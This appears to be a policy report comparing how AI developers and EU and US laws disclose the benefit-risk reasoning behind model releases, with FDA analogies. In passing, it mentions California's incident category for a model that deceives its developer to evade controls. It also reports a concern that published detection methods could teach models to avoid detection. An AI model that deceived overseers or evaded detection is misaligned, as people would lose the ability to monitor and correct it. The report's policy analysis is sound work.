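| Next training run delayed (November) | A higher standard of security and alignment | Options, cost of delay, a date for review | Apparently none |

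The companies give much more information about what a model can do and how they restricted it than about the value judgement behind their decisions. They use the phrases "sufficiently minimize", "safety standards" and "a higher standard" without stating the limit on risk that each implies, and neither company explains how it weighed lost benefits against the harm avoided. In their main accounts of the Mythos restriction, the Astra release and the training delay, the companies write "we" without naming who decided or reporting any internal objections.

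Developers used different baselines for different subjects. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2023. OpenAI compared Astra's behaviour with that of its own earlier model, and Amodei measured the delay against competitors' progress. Each comparison makes sense for its purpose, but readers can't combine them to estimate how much risk a decision adds.

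Developers publish less evidence for decisions to withhold a model than for decisions to release one. They normally publish a system card with test results at launch, but can announce in a single sentence that they are shelving a model. Mythos Preview was an exception, and Anthropic noted that it had never before published a system card for a model it wasn't making generally available. Companies also discuss what they lose by holding back, though often late or for another audience. Anthropic acknowledged the lead it gave up by holding back Mythos, and warned investors that caution might reduce its revenue.

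A company that withholds a model as a precaution still has reason to explain the decision. Withholding exposes fewer people to the model, but those who would have benefited lose something, and staff may go on using it. If the stated reason is vague, readers can't tell caution from an ordinary business decision. A long public account of the model's abilities could help attackers or rivals, but the company could protect sensitive details and still publish which standard the model failed, by roughly how much, and what would allow its release.

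OpenAI's framework shaped both of its decisions, though the wording that decided them was vague, while much of Anthropic's restraint came from choices its policy didn't require. Those choices may have been wise, but Anthropic can reverse them without breaking a rule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". For Anthropic's delay, that would mean publishing the security and alignment standard before January and letting an outside evaluator confirm that the company had met it when training began.

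## What the law requires developers to disclose

None of the AI safety laws in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois requires a developer to publish why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. The European rules call for a written justification of the risk, but developers send it to a regulator. California requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

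### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers specific to such models. A company can show that it complies by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code's safety chapter calls for a framework that covers all the company's models and a Model Report on each model before it goes on sale.

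In the framework, the company describes and justifies its criteria for accepting a risk. For weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, the criteria must be measurable tiers defined by what a model can do. The company may add estimates of risk, but it can comply by using the tiers alone, without stating a risk tolerance. It must still explain why the tiers keep the risks acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model or attackers get around its safeguards.

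Companies must estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk, but they can use words instead of numbers. The Code's examples of acceptable estimates include a score of "moderate", a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. Only the last format would let a regulator compare the risk with the limits used in aviation or nuclear power.

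CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but argues that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release because they define their criteria beforehand. This protection is limited because a company only has to confirm its framework two weeks before the model goes on sale, when it probably has most of its test results. The company must record how and why it changed an existing framework, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could at least see a late change.

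The Model Report is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a record of the decision. In it, the company gives:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- a description of how it decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision

The developer also supplies its risk estimates, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples from each. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI commits to documenting why it accepts a risk, a commitment that closely follows this part of the Code.

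The company must send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on sale, and can redact only what national security law requires. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late, but must send without delay its reasons for going ahead. It must also record its key decisions on risk and show them to the office on request.

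The public gets much less. A company has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report has to describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to include the justification or explain how the company made its decision. The company doesn't have to publish a summary of a model's report if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

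Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. The Act lets it demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and request that a company restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How well it can use these powers depends on its staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected it to cover only 5 to 15 companies, but still wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

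### Whether benefits may count in Europe

The Code's rules on accepting risk don't mention benefits. They require a company's decision to take into account "at least" the information from its risk analysis, so a company could argue that it may also consider benefits. One of the Code's aims is to support innovation, and its introduction encourages safeguards that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

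The stronger argument is that the Code does not let a company accept more risk because its model is useful. A company may go ahead only if it has found the *risks* acceptable under criteria it wrote beforehand. Under the Code, readers are to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. The passage on biomedical capabilities concerns the choice of safeguards. It gives a company a reason to look for a more precise filter, but does not permit it to accept more risk.

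As with any limit on risk, benefits can still influence where the company sets its tiers. If it chose a looser biology tier to keep a model for medical research on the market, an honest justification to the AI Office would include that reason. But the company could also defend the tier on risk grounds alone, and the office might never learn the real reason.

### California's published summaries

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

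The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews both "as part of the decision to deploy". The developer doesn't have to state what review result would stop a release. The EU Code requires more on this point, because a developer must have criteria for accepting a risk and justify them.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and discloses how far outside evaluators were involved. It also lists the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A developer can meet these requirements without explaining why it considered the results good enough. The list of intended uses comes closest to describing benefits, but an entry such as "medical research"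 doesn't show how much research the model would advance.

A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The developer also assesses the risks from its own use of its models. It sends summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

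The law's definition of catastrophic risk sets part of the baseline. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore disregard instructions that are already in a textbook, but must count those available only from a rival's model. In the invented case from earlier, where rivals' models would have enabled three quarters of the attacks anyway, the developer couldn't use this exclusion to reduce its risk from 8 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. It could still dispute whether its model would "materially contribute" to the attacks.

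SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers voluntary statements as well as required ones, so a company that chose to publish a risk tolerance or a probability of catastrophe could face legal consequences if it knew the figure was wrong.

In the law's introductory findings, California's legislature mentions benefits such as advances in medicine and wildfire prevention, and calls for policy to "balance the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks". But the law doesn't require developers to show how they weigh benefits against risks.

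Developers must publish a justification within 30 days if they make a material change to their framework. It is unclear whether this would cover a change like Meta's in April 2026, when it dropped its promise to consider benefits in release decisions. The promise affected how Meta would decide on releases, but benefits aren't among the ten subjects that a framework must cover.

A company can write one framework for both California and the EU. METR (2025) published a template that marks which parts come from the Code and which from SB 53. The Code has stricter rules on accepting risk, so Californians may learn more from a company that publishes its full European framework than from one that publishes only what California requires.

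### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists safety plans, transparency reports and a duty to report incidents within 72 hours among its main provisions. Lawmakers dropped an earlier requirement for outside audits.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing the same core template. New York's law is therefore likely to have the same gaps as California's SB 53, requiring public summaries of risk but no account of benefits or of how developers weigh them against risks. New York could go further without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets a new state office write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier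 AI Models*, 2026). The office might, for example, define what a summary of a risk assessment must contain, if its powers extend that far.

The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, in July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither of the other states requires this. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). As in California, developers must send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. These go to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency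 Standards* (2026).

According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill includes rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. An auditor may therefore see evidence that the public can't, such as the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. But a compliance audit can be only as demanding as the rules it checks. If a company promises in its framework that a safety panel will review every model, the auditor can confirm that the panel met, but there is no number to check when the promise is for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk. An audit would reveal much more about a company that had stated a risk tolerance, because the auditor could report whether the company's own estimates stayed below it.

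### Justifying a risk to a regulator and publishing the weighing

A developer's explanation has different readers and different contents depending on whether it must justify a risk to a regulator or publish how it weighed benefits against risks. Suppose the developer in the invented case improves its safeguards until they stop 90% of attacks, which reduces the yearly risk from 40 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. To justify the risk to the AI Office, it could report the model's tier, the 90% figure and the safety margin, and explain why the result is acceptable under its criteria.

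If the developer published its weighing, it would have to say that it expected the model to save 100 lives a year and cause 4 deaths, and that it counted each death caused as heavily as, say, five lives saved. It would also have to explain why it didn't delay the release. A three-month delay would have meant 25 fewer lives saved, but it would have avoided one expected death and any later deaths that better safeguards could prevent.

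The AI Office could use the first account to check whether the developer had followed its own criteria. With the second, a doctor could challenge the figure of 100 lives, and someone who had no use for the model could object to the weight of five. Lawmakers could also require developers to publish the justification or to give the regulator the full weighing. So far, the EU requires developers to give the regulator a justification, and California requires them to publish results but not a justification. Neither requires them to disclose the full weighing to anyone.

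As a regulator, the AI Office can ask for more test samples and compare several companies' criteria, which the public can't do. It might discover that one company calls a risk "moderate" when another would refuse to release a model with the same risk. But the AI Act protects the confidentiality of what companies submit, so the first company's customers might never find out.

Reporting to a regulator also matters after a release, when new evidence may undermine the original reasoning. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and contrasts this with recent doubts about whether US state laws can handle such events. In California, for example, most categories of reportable incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining category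 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. The European Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable and requires a first report within five days. It also requires the company to update its Model Report if an incident materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk.

### What each law would reveal about Astra

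Cyberattacks were the main danger from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and these laws treat them differently. The EU Code covers models that make sophisticated attacks easier for criminals. California's definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack that Astra carried out alone could count, but the same attack by a hacker who directed Astra at each step apparently would not. OpenAI could therefore leave much of the danger out of its California summary, although its own framework covers both kinds of attack.

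The table shows the minimum that each law would require OpenAI to disclose about a release like Astra. It treats the Illinois audits as if they had already begun. New York's requirements should be close to California's.

| Item | To the EU's AI Office | To the public in the EU | To the public in California | Added by Illinois's audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options compared | Not required | Not required | Restrictions on use, but no alternatives | Nothing specific |
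| Limit on acceptable risk | Criteria and their justification, with no number required | At most a summary | Capability thresholds only | Whether OpenAI followed its framework |
| Risk estimate | Probability and severity, in words or numbers, with test results | High-level results | Summary of assessments and results | Nothing specific |
| Benefits | Not required | Not required | Intended uses only | Nothing specific |
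| Rule or weights | How the criteria apply, without weights | At most a summary | How OpenAI reviews risks and safeguards before release | Whether OpenAI carried out that review |
| Baseline | Risk with and without safeguards | Not required | Partly set by the law's definition | Nothing specific |
| Who decided, dissent and reversal | How OpenAI decided and what would undermine its reasons, but not dissent | Not required | General governance and the role of outside evaluators | Whether OpenAI followed its governance rules |

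The public would see part of the third item under both the European and the Californian rules, and small parts of several others. The AI Office would see considerably more, including the conditions that would undermine the decision. OpenAI's public account of the release did not include those conditions.

OpenAI disclosed that Astra's safeguards would interrupt some legitimate work. None of the laws in the table required developers to disclose this kind of lost benefit.

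The EU rules also affect the seventh item by encouraging companies to divide responsibility in a particular way. Under the Code, a company is presumed to have allocated responsibilities properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or product development. In the same arrangement, the executives who manage the risk also run those parts of the business. A description of how such a company made its decision should show the AI Office whether the executive who monitors risk had any real influence.

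### Federal proposals and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it doesn't create a legal duty to disclose.

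Several proposals would go further, including one to have CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluate each frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as effective as CAISI's ability to finish evaluations on time. The institute suggests that having the government assess models could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading developers to cover.

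Anthropic (2026) proposed its Advanced AI Framework in June, mainly for the federal government. Under the framework, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering the risk that remains in each category after safeguards. The public version would have to include enough of the reasoning for a reader to reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone with all the developer's information. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report would publish a review stating any disagreement with the main conclusions.

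That standard for redactions is stricter than California's because it depends on whether readers can still follow the argument. But Anthropic's proposed law would not require the risk report to cover benefits, so its competitors would not have to explain whether benefits justify the risks, as Anthropic's own policy requires it to do.

The proposal also does not define its most important limit. One option would let a government agency act if a risk assessment or an independent evaluation found that a developer's models posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite their safeguards. The remedies could include fines and a ban on releasing further models, and the agency might have to ask a court to impose them.

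Anthropic writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its summary of the proposal, that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". It says the power to block releases would go beyond current law and the bills then before Congress. Anthropic opposes any federal law that would override state laws on catastrophic risk but is weaker than its own proposal.

Amodei called for further requirements on 30 November, when he announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run. As Mathur describes the plan, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they considered the risks unacceptable. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.

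An assessment before training could influence whether a company builds a model at all. None of the current laws clearly requires one, although the EU Code does apply its rules on acceptable risk to development. The plan would also let a regulator overrule a company's judgement of what risk is acceptable. To do so consistently, the regulator would need its own risk tolerance, and the public would have the same interest in seeing that number and the reasons for it. Mathur's account doesn't include a duty to publish either, or any role for benefits in the regulator's decision.

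## Arguments for and against requiring disclosure of factors and weights

A law could require developers to publish the factors they weigh before releasing a model, such as expected deaths, medical benefits and the harm from delaying release. It could also require them to publish how much weight they gave each factor. Anthropic voluntarily publishes some of its factors, but none of the main developers publishes the weight it gives each one.

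### Risk without consent, and decisions for profit

One argument for disclosure starts from consent:

1. A catastrophe involving an AI model would harm people who never agreed to the risk.
2. Anyone who exposes others to a serious risk without their agreement owes them reasons they can examine.
3. Those reasons include how heavily the developer counted their deaths against the model's benefits.
4. The developer should therefore publish its factors and weights.

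Collman, Rogero and Brewer raise the same concern in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, asking how much residual risk OpenAI will accept "on humanity's behalf". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their essay in a series that presents its authors' own views.

The best reply is that publishing a weight doesn't give anyone a choice about the risk. A farmer who reads that a company counts her death as heavily as five lives saved still can't opt out. If the problem is consent, a legislature that represents her should set the limit. But legislators could set a better limit if they knew what risks companies accept now, and she could complain to them about a specific figure.

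Another argument for requiring disclosure is that the company that judges a release also profits from it, and outsiders can correct for any bias only if they can see the judgements behind the decision. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic, under its new policy, will "effectively be grading its own homework". Collman and colleagues expect that an honest estimate of the total risk would put off investors and make policymakers ask whether these companies should exist, which gives the companies a strong reason not to produce one.

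Commercial interests enter the weighing at Anthropic, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped design it. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says the company should not treat business needs as having "approximately no value compared to risk reduction". He thinks that a company that did so would become uncompetitive and that its rivals wouldn't copy its safety practices. This position is reasonable, and it implies that the weight on business needs is above zero, but readers still don't know how much extra risk Anthropic would accept for a month's revenue.

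Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the company that profits would still set the weights. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends independent safety boards with the authority to halt development. Such boards would address the conflict more directly, but they would also have to set weights, and the public would have the same reasons for wanting to know them.

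### Checking one decision against the next

Published weights would let outsiders check whether a company applies the same standard to each decision. Suppose a developer delays a model for three months to avoid one expected death, though the model would have saved 25 lives in that time. The delay makes sense only if causing one death is worse than failing to save 25 people. Later the developer releases another model that will save 60 lives a year and cause six expected deaths, which makes sense only if causing one death is less bad than failing to save ten people. If the company had published its weights, it would have to explain whether it had changed its standard or made an exception.

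In this example, a reader could find the inconsistency from the estimates alone, provided the developer also published them for the model it delayed.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that companies use only internally. Disclosure creates a record that outsiders can compare with a company's later claims and actions.

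Some evidence suggests that this kind of record affects behaviour. Anthropic published a report on its safeguards after strengthening them in May 2025. Karnofsky recalls that when staff later considered exempting a customer from the filters, or changing how the filters worked, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thinks this discourages changes that increase risk without forbidding them, though he is an insider describing a practice he favours. Having to explain changes also can't prevent mistakes that nobody has noticed. During the same period, Anthropic's filters failed to cover contractors' chats for almost a year.

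Critics of this argument can say that consistency is a low standard, since a company could consistently give no weight to deaths abroad. A company should also change its weights when it learns something, and Karnofsky wants people to judge revisions on their merits instead of assuming that any loosening is bad. If every published change brings accusations of bad faith, companies have a reason to write vaguely from the start. A critic can judge a change separately from how the company disclosed it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz dislikes Anthropic's move towards relying on its own judgement that benefits exceed risks, but gives the company credit for announcing it openly instead of quietly changing the policy just before a release.

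A related argument is that auditors can check a decision only against a stated rule. The statement "the benefits justify the risks" doesn't specify how large the benefits have to be. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) was able to dispute the survey behind one of Anthropic's risk ratings because Anthropic had described the survey. METR had no comparable account of how Anthropic weighed benefits. But auditors can read the rule in private, so this argument supports disclosure to them but doesn't by itself justify publishing the rule.

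### The demand to estimate total risk

Collman and colleagues think a developer's safety framework should go beyond listing factors and aim to estimate the total risk that its approach poses to society, and to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. They reviewed five frameworks, the latest from March 2025, and found that none included a process for producing probabilities. Anthropic's Risk Reports came later, but the February 2026 report still gave its ratings in words.

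They ask developers to publish at least:

- the total risk they expect to cause
- how reliable they think their safeguards are
- how often their tests miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and what trade-off between the two they accept
- how much residual risk they will accept
- how they arrived at each number

A developer that justifies its work by its benefits should also estimate how likely and how large the main benefits are.

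The word "total" matters because a list of known dangers leaves out the unknown ones. Suppose a developer estimates that the dangers on its list carry a yearly risk of catastrophe of 4 in 10,000. It also estimates a 2% chance that its model has a dangerous ability nobody has thought to test, and a 5% chance each year that such an ability would lead to catastrophe. The untested ability adds 10 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, which is most of the total of 14 in 10,000.

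Anthropic's 2025 policy left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company didn't yet understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that Anthropic could justify the omission with a well-supported claim that the risk is below a stated percentage, but not with a lack of understanding. This criticism doesn't depend on their wider view that superintelligent AI would most likely bring disaster.

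However, their rule only weighs benefits against risks, so it sets no ceiling on risk. Suppose a developer expected its work to save 100 million lives and put the chance of killing all 8 billion people at 1%. The expected deaths would be 80 million, so if a death caused and a life saved count equally, the rule would allow the developer to go ahead. At 2%, expected deaths would be 160 million and the developer would have to stop. Few people would accept either gamble, and nobody can tell 1% from 2% in a case like this. Those who proposed the rule suspect that an honest accounting would show an unacceptable risk even before anyone considered the benefits, which suggests that the rule also needs a ceiling.

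### Whether the numbers would mean anything

Opponents of numerical disclosure argue that developers have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, so they could only guess at the probability of one, and readers would treat the guess as a measurement.

Collman and colleagues answer that "the whole point" of publishing the numbers is to let people say they are wrong. They would accept even a rough estimate, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe in ways nobody has anticipated. An estimate that is right only to within a factor of ten can still be useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for a very different response from a 0.2% chance.

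The objection is also much weaker against weights than against probabilities. A company can be badly wrong about the chance of an attack, but its weights are choices rather than estimates, so they can't be inaccurate, though others may find them indefensible.

A harder problem is that the company may not have weights to disclose. Executives may read the test results, argue and agree to a release without anyone saying how many lives saved would make up for a death. A law requiring companies to disclose weights would make them invent some afterwards, and they would naturally choose weights that supported the decision, which would be easy to do. In the earlier worked example of a catastrophe that would kill 1 million people, restricted release is the best option at any weight from about 0.5 to about 7, so a company that had already chosen restricted release could publish any figure in that range.

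FDA's experience suggests that setting explicit weights can help reviewers make a decision. Eggers, Krishnamurti and Fischhoff (2026), in *Applied behavioral and decision sciences*, describe a 2019 application to use the drug ticagrelor to prevent first heart attacks and strokes. In the trial data, the drug seemed to cause more harm, such as major bleeding, than it prevented. The reviewers thought this comparison ignored how serious each outcome was, so specialist staff asked them to give each outcome a weight and built a numerical model. This work led the reviewers to re-examine some important uncertainties, and FDA approved the new use with more confidence.

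The choice of weights can change such a result. For example, a hypothetical drug might prevent 10 heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients but cause 14 major bleeds. If reviewers weight all these events equally, the harms outweigh the benefits. If they count each heart attack or stroke as twice as bad as a bleed, the benefits outweigh the harms by 20 to 14. A sceptic would say that reviewers who wanted to approve the drug could have picked any weight above 1.4 to get this result.

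FDA had some protection against this because the staff who collected the weights in the ticagrelor case worked outside both the review teams and the executives' chain of command. An AI developer could copy that arrangement and record its weights before it saw the test results. It would then have to use the same weights for its next model or explain why not, so it would have less reason to invent a weight to suit one release.

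Eggers and colleagues report that reasoning in words, without numerical weights, was often enough. In 2020 FDA had to decide how to respond to possible psychiatric side effects of montelukast, a medicine for asthma and allergies. Staff helped the reviewers list their objectives, including keeping the drug available to patients who needed it and staying consistent with earlier decisions, and assess each option against them. FDA narrowed the drug's use for allergies and required its most prominent kind of warning. An AI developer could similarly record its factors and options even without numerical weights.

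Combining several risks into one judgement is difficult even without numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem how to decide whether the total risk is acceptable when some risks are much easier to measure than others and the risks can affect one another. It also raises the question of how developers could apply their criteria consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. A law that required developers to disclose weights today would have to let each company choose its own method, which would limit such comparisons.

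### Lawsuits and candid records

Kierans and colleagues argue that better records would protect careful developers. US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable as well as what is customary, and voluntary standards can serve as evidence of what is reasonable. In 1932, a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not carrying a working radio, even though going without one was common, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. A developer that can show how it weighed a risk, and that it followed recognised standards, is therefore better able to defend itself after an accident than one that cannot.

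They want the US standards agency NIST to add "transparent documentation of risk trade-off decisions and their rationale" to its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. They cite a study of nuclear power, based on consultations with judges, attorneys and insurers, which concluded that thorough governance records can reduce a company's liability and help it obtain insurance. They also cite research on Japan before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance allowed people to overlook safety problems they didn't want to know about.

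However, the same record could make a developer lose a case. Suppose a developer wrote down that a $2 million filter would reduce the yearly chance of a $14 billion catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, and then decided against the filter. By its own figures, it declined to spend $2 million to avoid $14 million a year in expected losses, much like the tugboat's owner. The developer arguably deserves to lose, but its lawyers would foresee the danger and might tell staff not to write such estimates down. The public would then have a vaguer record, and the company would have less reason to do the calculation at all.

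Kierans and colleagues base their case on analogies with other industries. They answer several objections, but not the concern that the threat of a lawsuit could tempt a company to play down a risk. Karnofsky gives this concern some indirect support, because he expects Anthropic's risk assessments to be more honest now that an unwelcome conclusion could no longer force a pause. He was writing about consequences Anthropic had imposed on itself, but the threat of a lawsuit could have a similar effect.

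One remedy would be to cap the liability of developers with certified records. Kierans and colleagues propose such a cap, modelled on a 1957 US law for the nuclear industry. It would make candour less expensive for developers. But if the damage exceeded the cap, victims would not be fully compensated, and many of them would be people who never agreed to the risk.

### Attackers, rivals and free speech

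Developers also object that a detailed account of residual risk might show attackers which safeguards are weakest, and that disclosure might show rivals how a company tests its models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* accepts that some concerns of this kind are legitimate.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the request of the state's governor, argues that the harm from disclosure depends on the kind of information. Developers can safely describe a general risk, especially if other models have already shown it. They should disclose a specific weakness carefully, first warning the companies that can fix it. Publishing what competitors already know does a company little or no harm.

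By this reasoning, weights are among the safest things to publish. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a company counts a death in a mass attack as ten times worse than other deaths. The accompanying estimates are more sensitive, since an attacker who reads "our filter misses 19% of requests phrased as fiction" learns what to try. A rival could also use a published weight on delay to predict how long a company would hold back a model, and time its own launch to match.

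A commenter on Karnofsky's post warns that publishing how a company detects misbehaviour and responds to it could teach future AI models to avoid detection, because developers train models on published text. This concern is about detection methods and thresholds, which a company could withhold while still publishing how it weighs benefits against harms.

In the United States, a disclosure law could also face a constitutional challenge. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that compelling a company to speak may raise First Amendment concerns. Requiring a developer to state how much weight it gives a life seems more open to that challenge than requiring it to report test results, because the developer would have to state its values as well as facts.

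### What happened when FDA published its reasons

Drug regulation offers some evidence about whether publishing reasoning helps. FDA introduced its structured form for new drug applications in March 2015, and the first completed forms became public late that year. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018) lists clearer and more consistent explanations among the form's aims.

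The form seems to have made the explanations clearer. Citeline's *US FDA's Benefit/Risk Framework Gets High Marks But Could Be Improved* reports that a consultant's evaluation found that the form successfully communicated FDA's reasons and was useful to companies planning new drugs. But people outside the agency had trouble finding the forms.

The evidence that the form made decisions more consistent is weaker. *Characterizing the FDA's Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment* (Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy, 2020) reports that FDA was still planning work on the clarity and consistency of its completed assessments five years after introducing the form. For a later evaluation, FDA hired the consultancy Booz Allen to ask outsiders whether the form was clear and useful. Their answers can show whether readers follow FDA's reasoning, but not whether FDA treated similar drugs alike. A direct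 test would compare decisions made before and after 2015 on drugs with similar benefits and risks.

*Predicting Regulatory Product Approvals* proposes scoring FDA's form numerically to predict which products the agency will approve. A similar method could help test decisions, because one that differed sharply from its predicted result would need an explanation. But AI developers release far fewer models than the number of drugs FDA reviews, so outsiders would have to examine each decision individually.

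Publishing information also doesn't guarantee that it reaches the people who need it. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes FDA reviews that run to hundreds of pages of technical language, most of which never appears on the labels that doctors and patients read. An AI developer could likewise comply with a disclosure law by putting its factors and weights deep in a long report. Most readers would find a short summary in a standard place more useful than a longer report.

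Some of the benefit comes from writing the assessment, even if no one publishes it. *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment* surveyed drug companies and found that 18 of the 20 that responded used a structured approach. Companies credited the approach with fewer and shorter meetings and better agreement within teams. One interviewee said it had led the company to stop drugs late in their final trials, after most of the money had been spent. These are companies' accounts of their own methods, but a decision to abandon an expensive drug is better evidence of a benefit than a claim that meetings improved.

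FDA has kept its approach mainly qualitative. Pink Sheet, which published the Citeline article, reports that a group of large drug companies has pressed for a quantitative method instead for more than a decade. The companies' position differs from that of AI developers, perhaps because FDA decides whether their products reach the market. A company can gain from knowing in advance the rule that someone else will use to judge it, while an AI developer that makes the decision itself keeps more freedom if nobody else knows its rule.

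For the same reason, a disclosure law may change little unless someone can act on what companies disclose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes this problem as "transparency washing", in which a company appears open without becoming more accountable. It recommends clear standards for what companies publish and a plan for analysing the information and using it in later decisions. A regulator might compare companies' weights every year and question any company that counted deaths much less heavily than its rivals.

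### Four ways to write the requirement

The arguments apply differently depending on what the law would require. The table compares four designs.

| Design | What the public would learn | Objections it meets | Objections it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors only | The company considered mass attacks, medical benefits and delay | Spurious numbers, decisions without weights, most worries about attackers and rivals | The company can list every factor and still decide as it likes |
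| Factors ranked by importance | Preventing mass attacks mattered more than medical benefits | Spurious numbers, and most worries about attackers and rivals | A ranking doesn't settle trade-offs, and the company can write it afterwards |
| Numerical weights with sensitivity analysis | How heavily each harm counts, and how far the weights could change before the decision did | Hidden changes of standard, and much of the worry about false precision | Lawsuits, invented weights, and some information for rivals |
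| Full disclosure to an auditor, with a public summary | Whether the decision follows from the company's own rule | Rules that auditors can't check, attackers and rivals | The people at risk can't examine the weights, and the auditor may lack independence |

A list of factors would be the easiest disclosure requirement to introduce. OpenAI has already promised something similar in a passage of its framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which covers any context about a model's development or capabilities that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". The list would be much more useful if the law also required an estimate for each factor, because readers could then use several decisions to infer limits on the weights. But the estimates would be open to the earlier objection about spurious numbers.

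As a compromise, companies could rank the factors instead of disclosing their weights, but a ranking would help only with options that differ by similar amounts on each factor. Suppose a company ranks deaths in a mass attack above lost medical benefits. If it applied the ranking strictly, it could never release a model that added even a 1 in a billion chance of an attack, however many patients the model would help. If it applied the ranking loosely, readers wouldn't know how much medical benefit it requires to accept a given risk.

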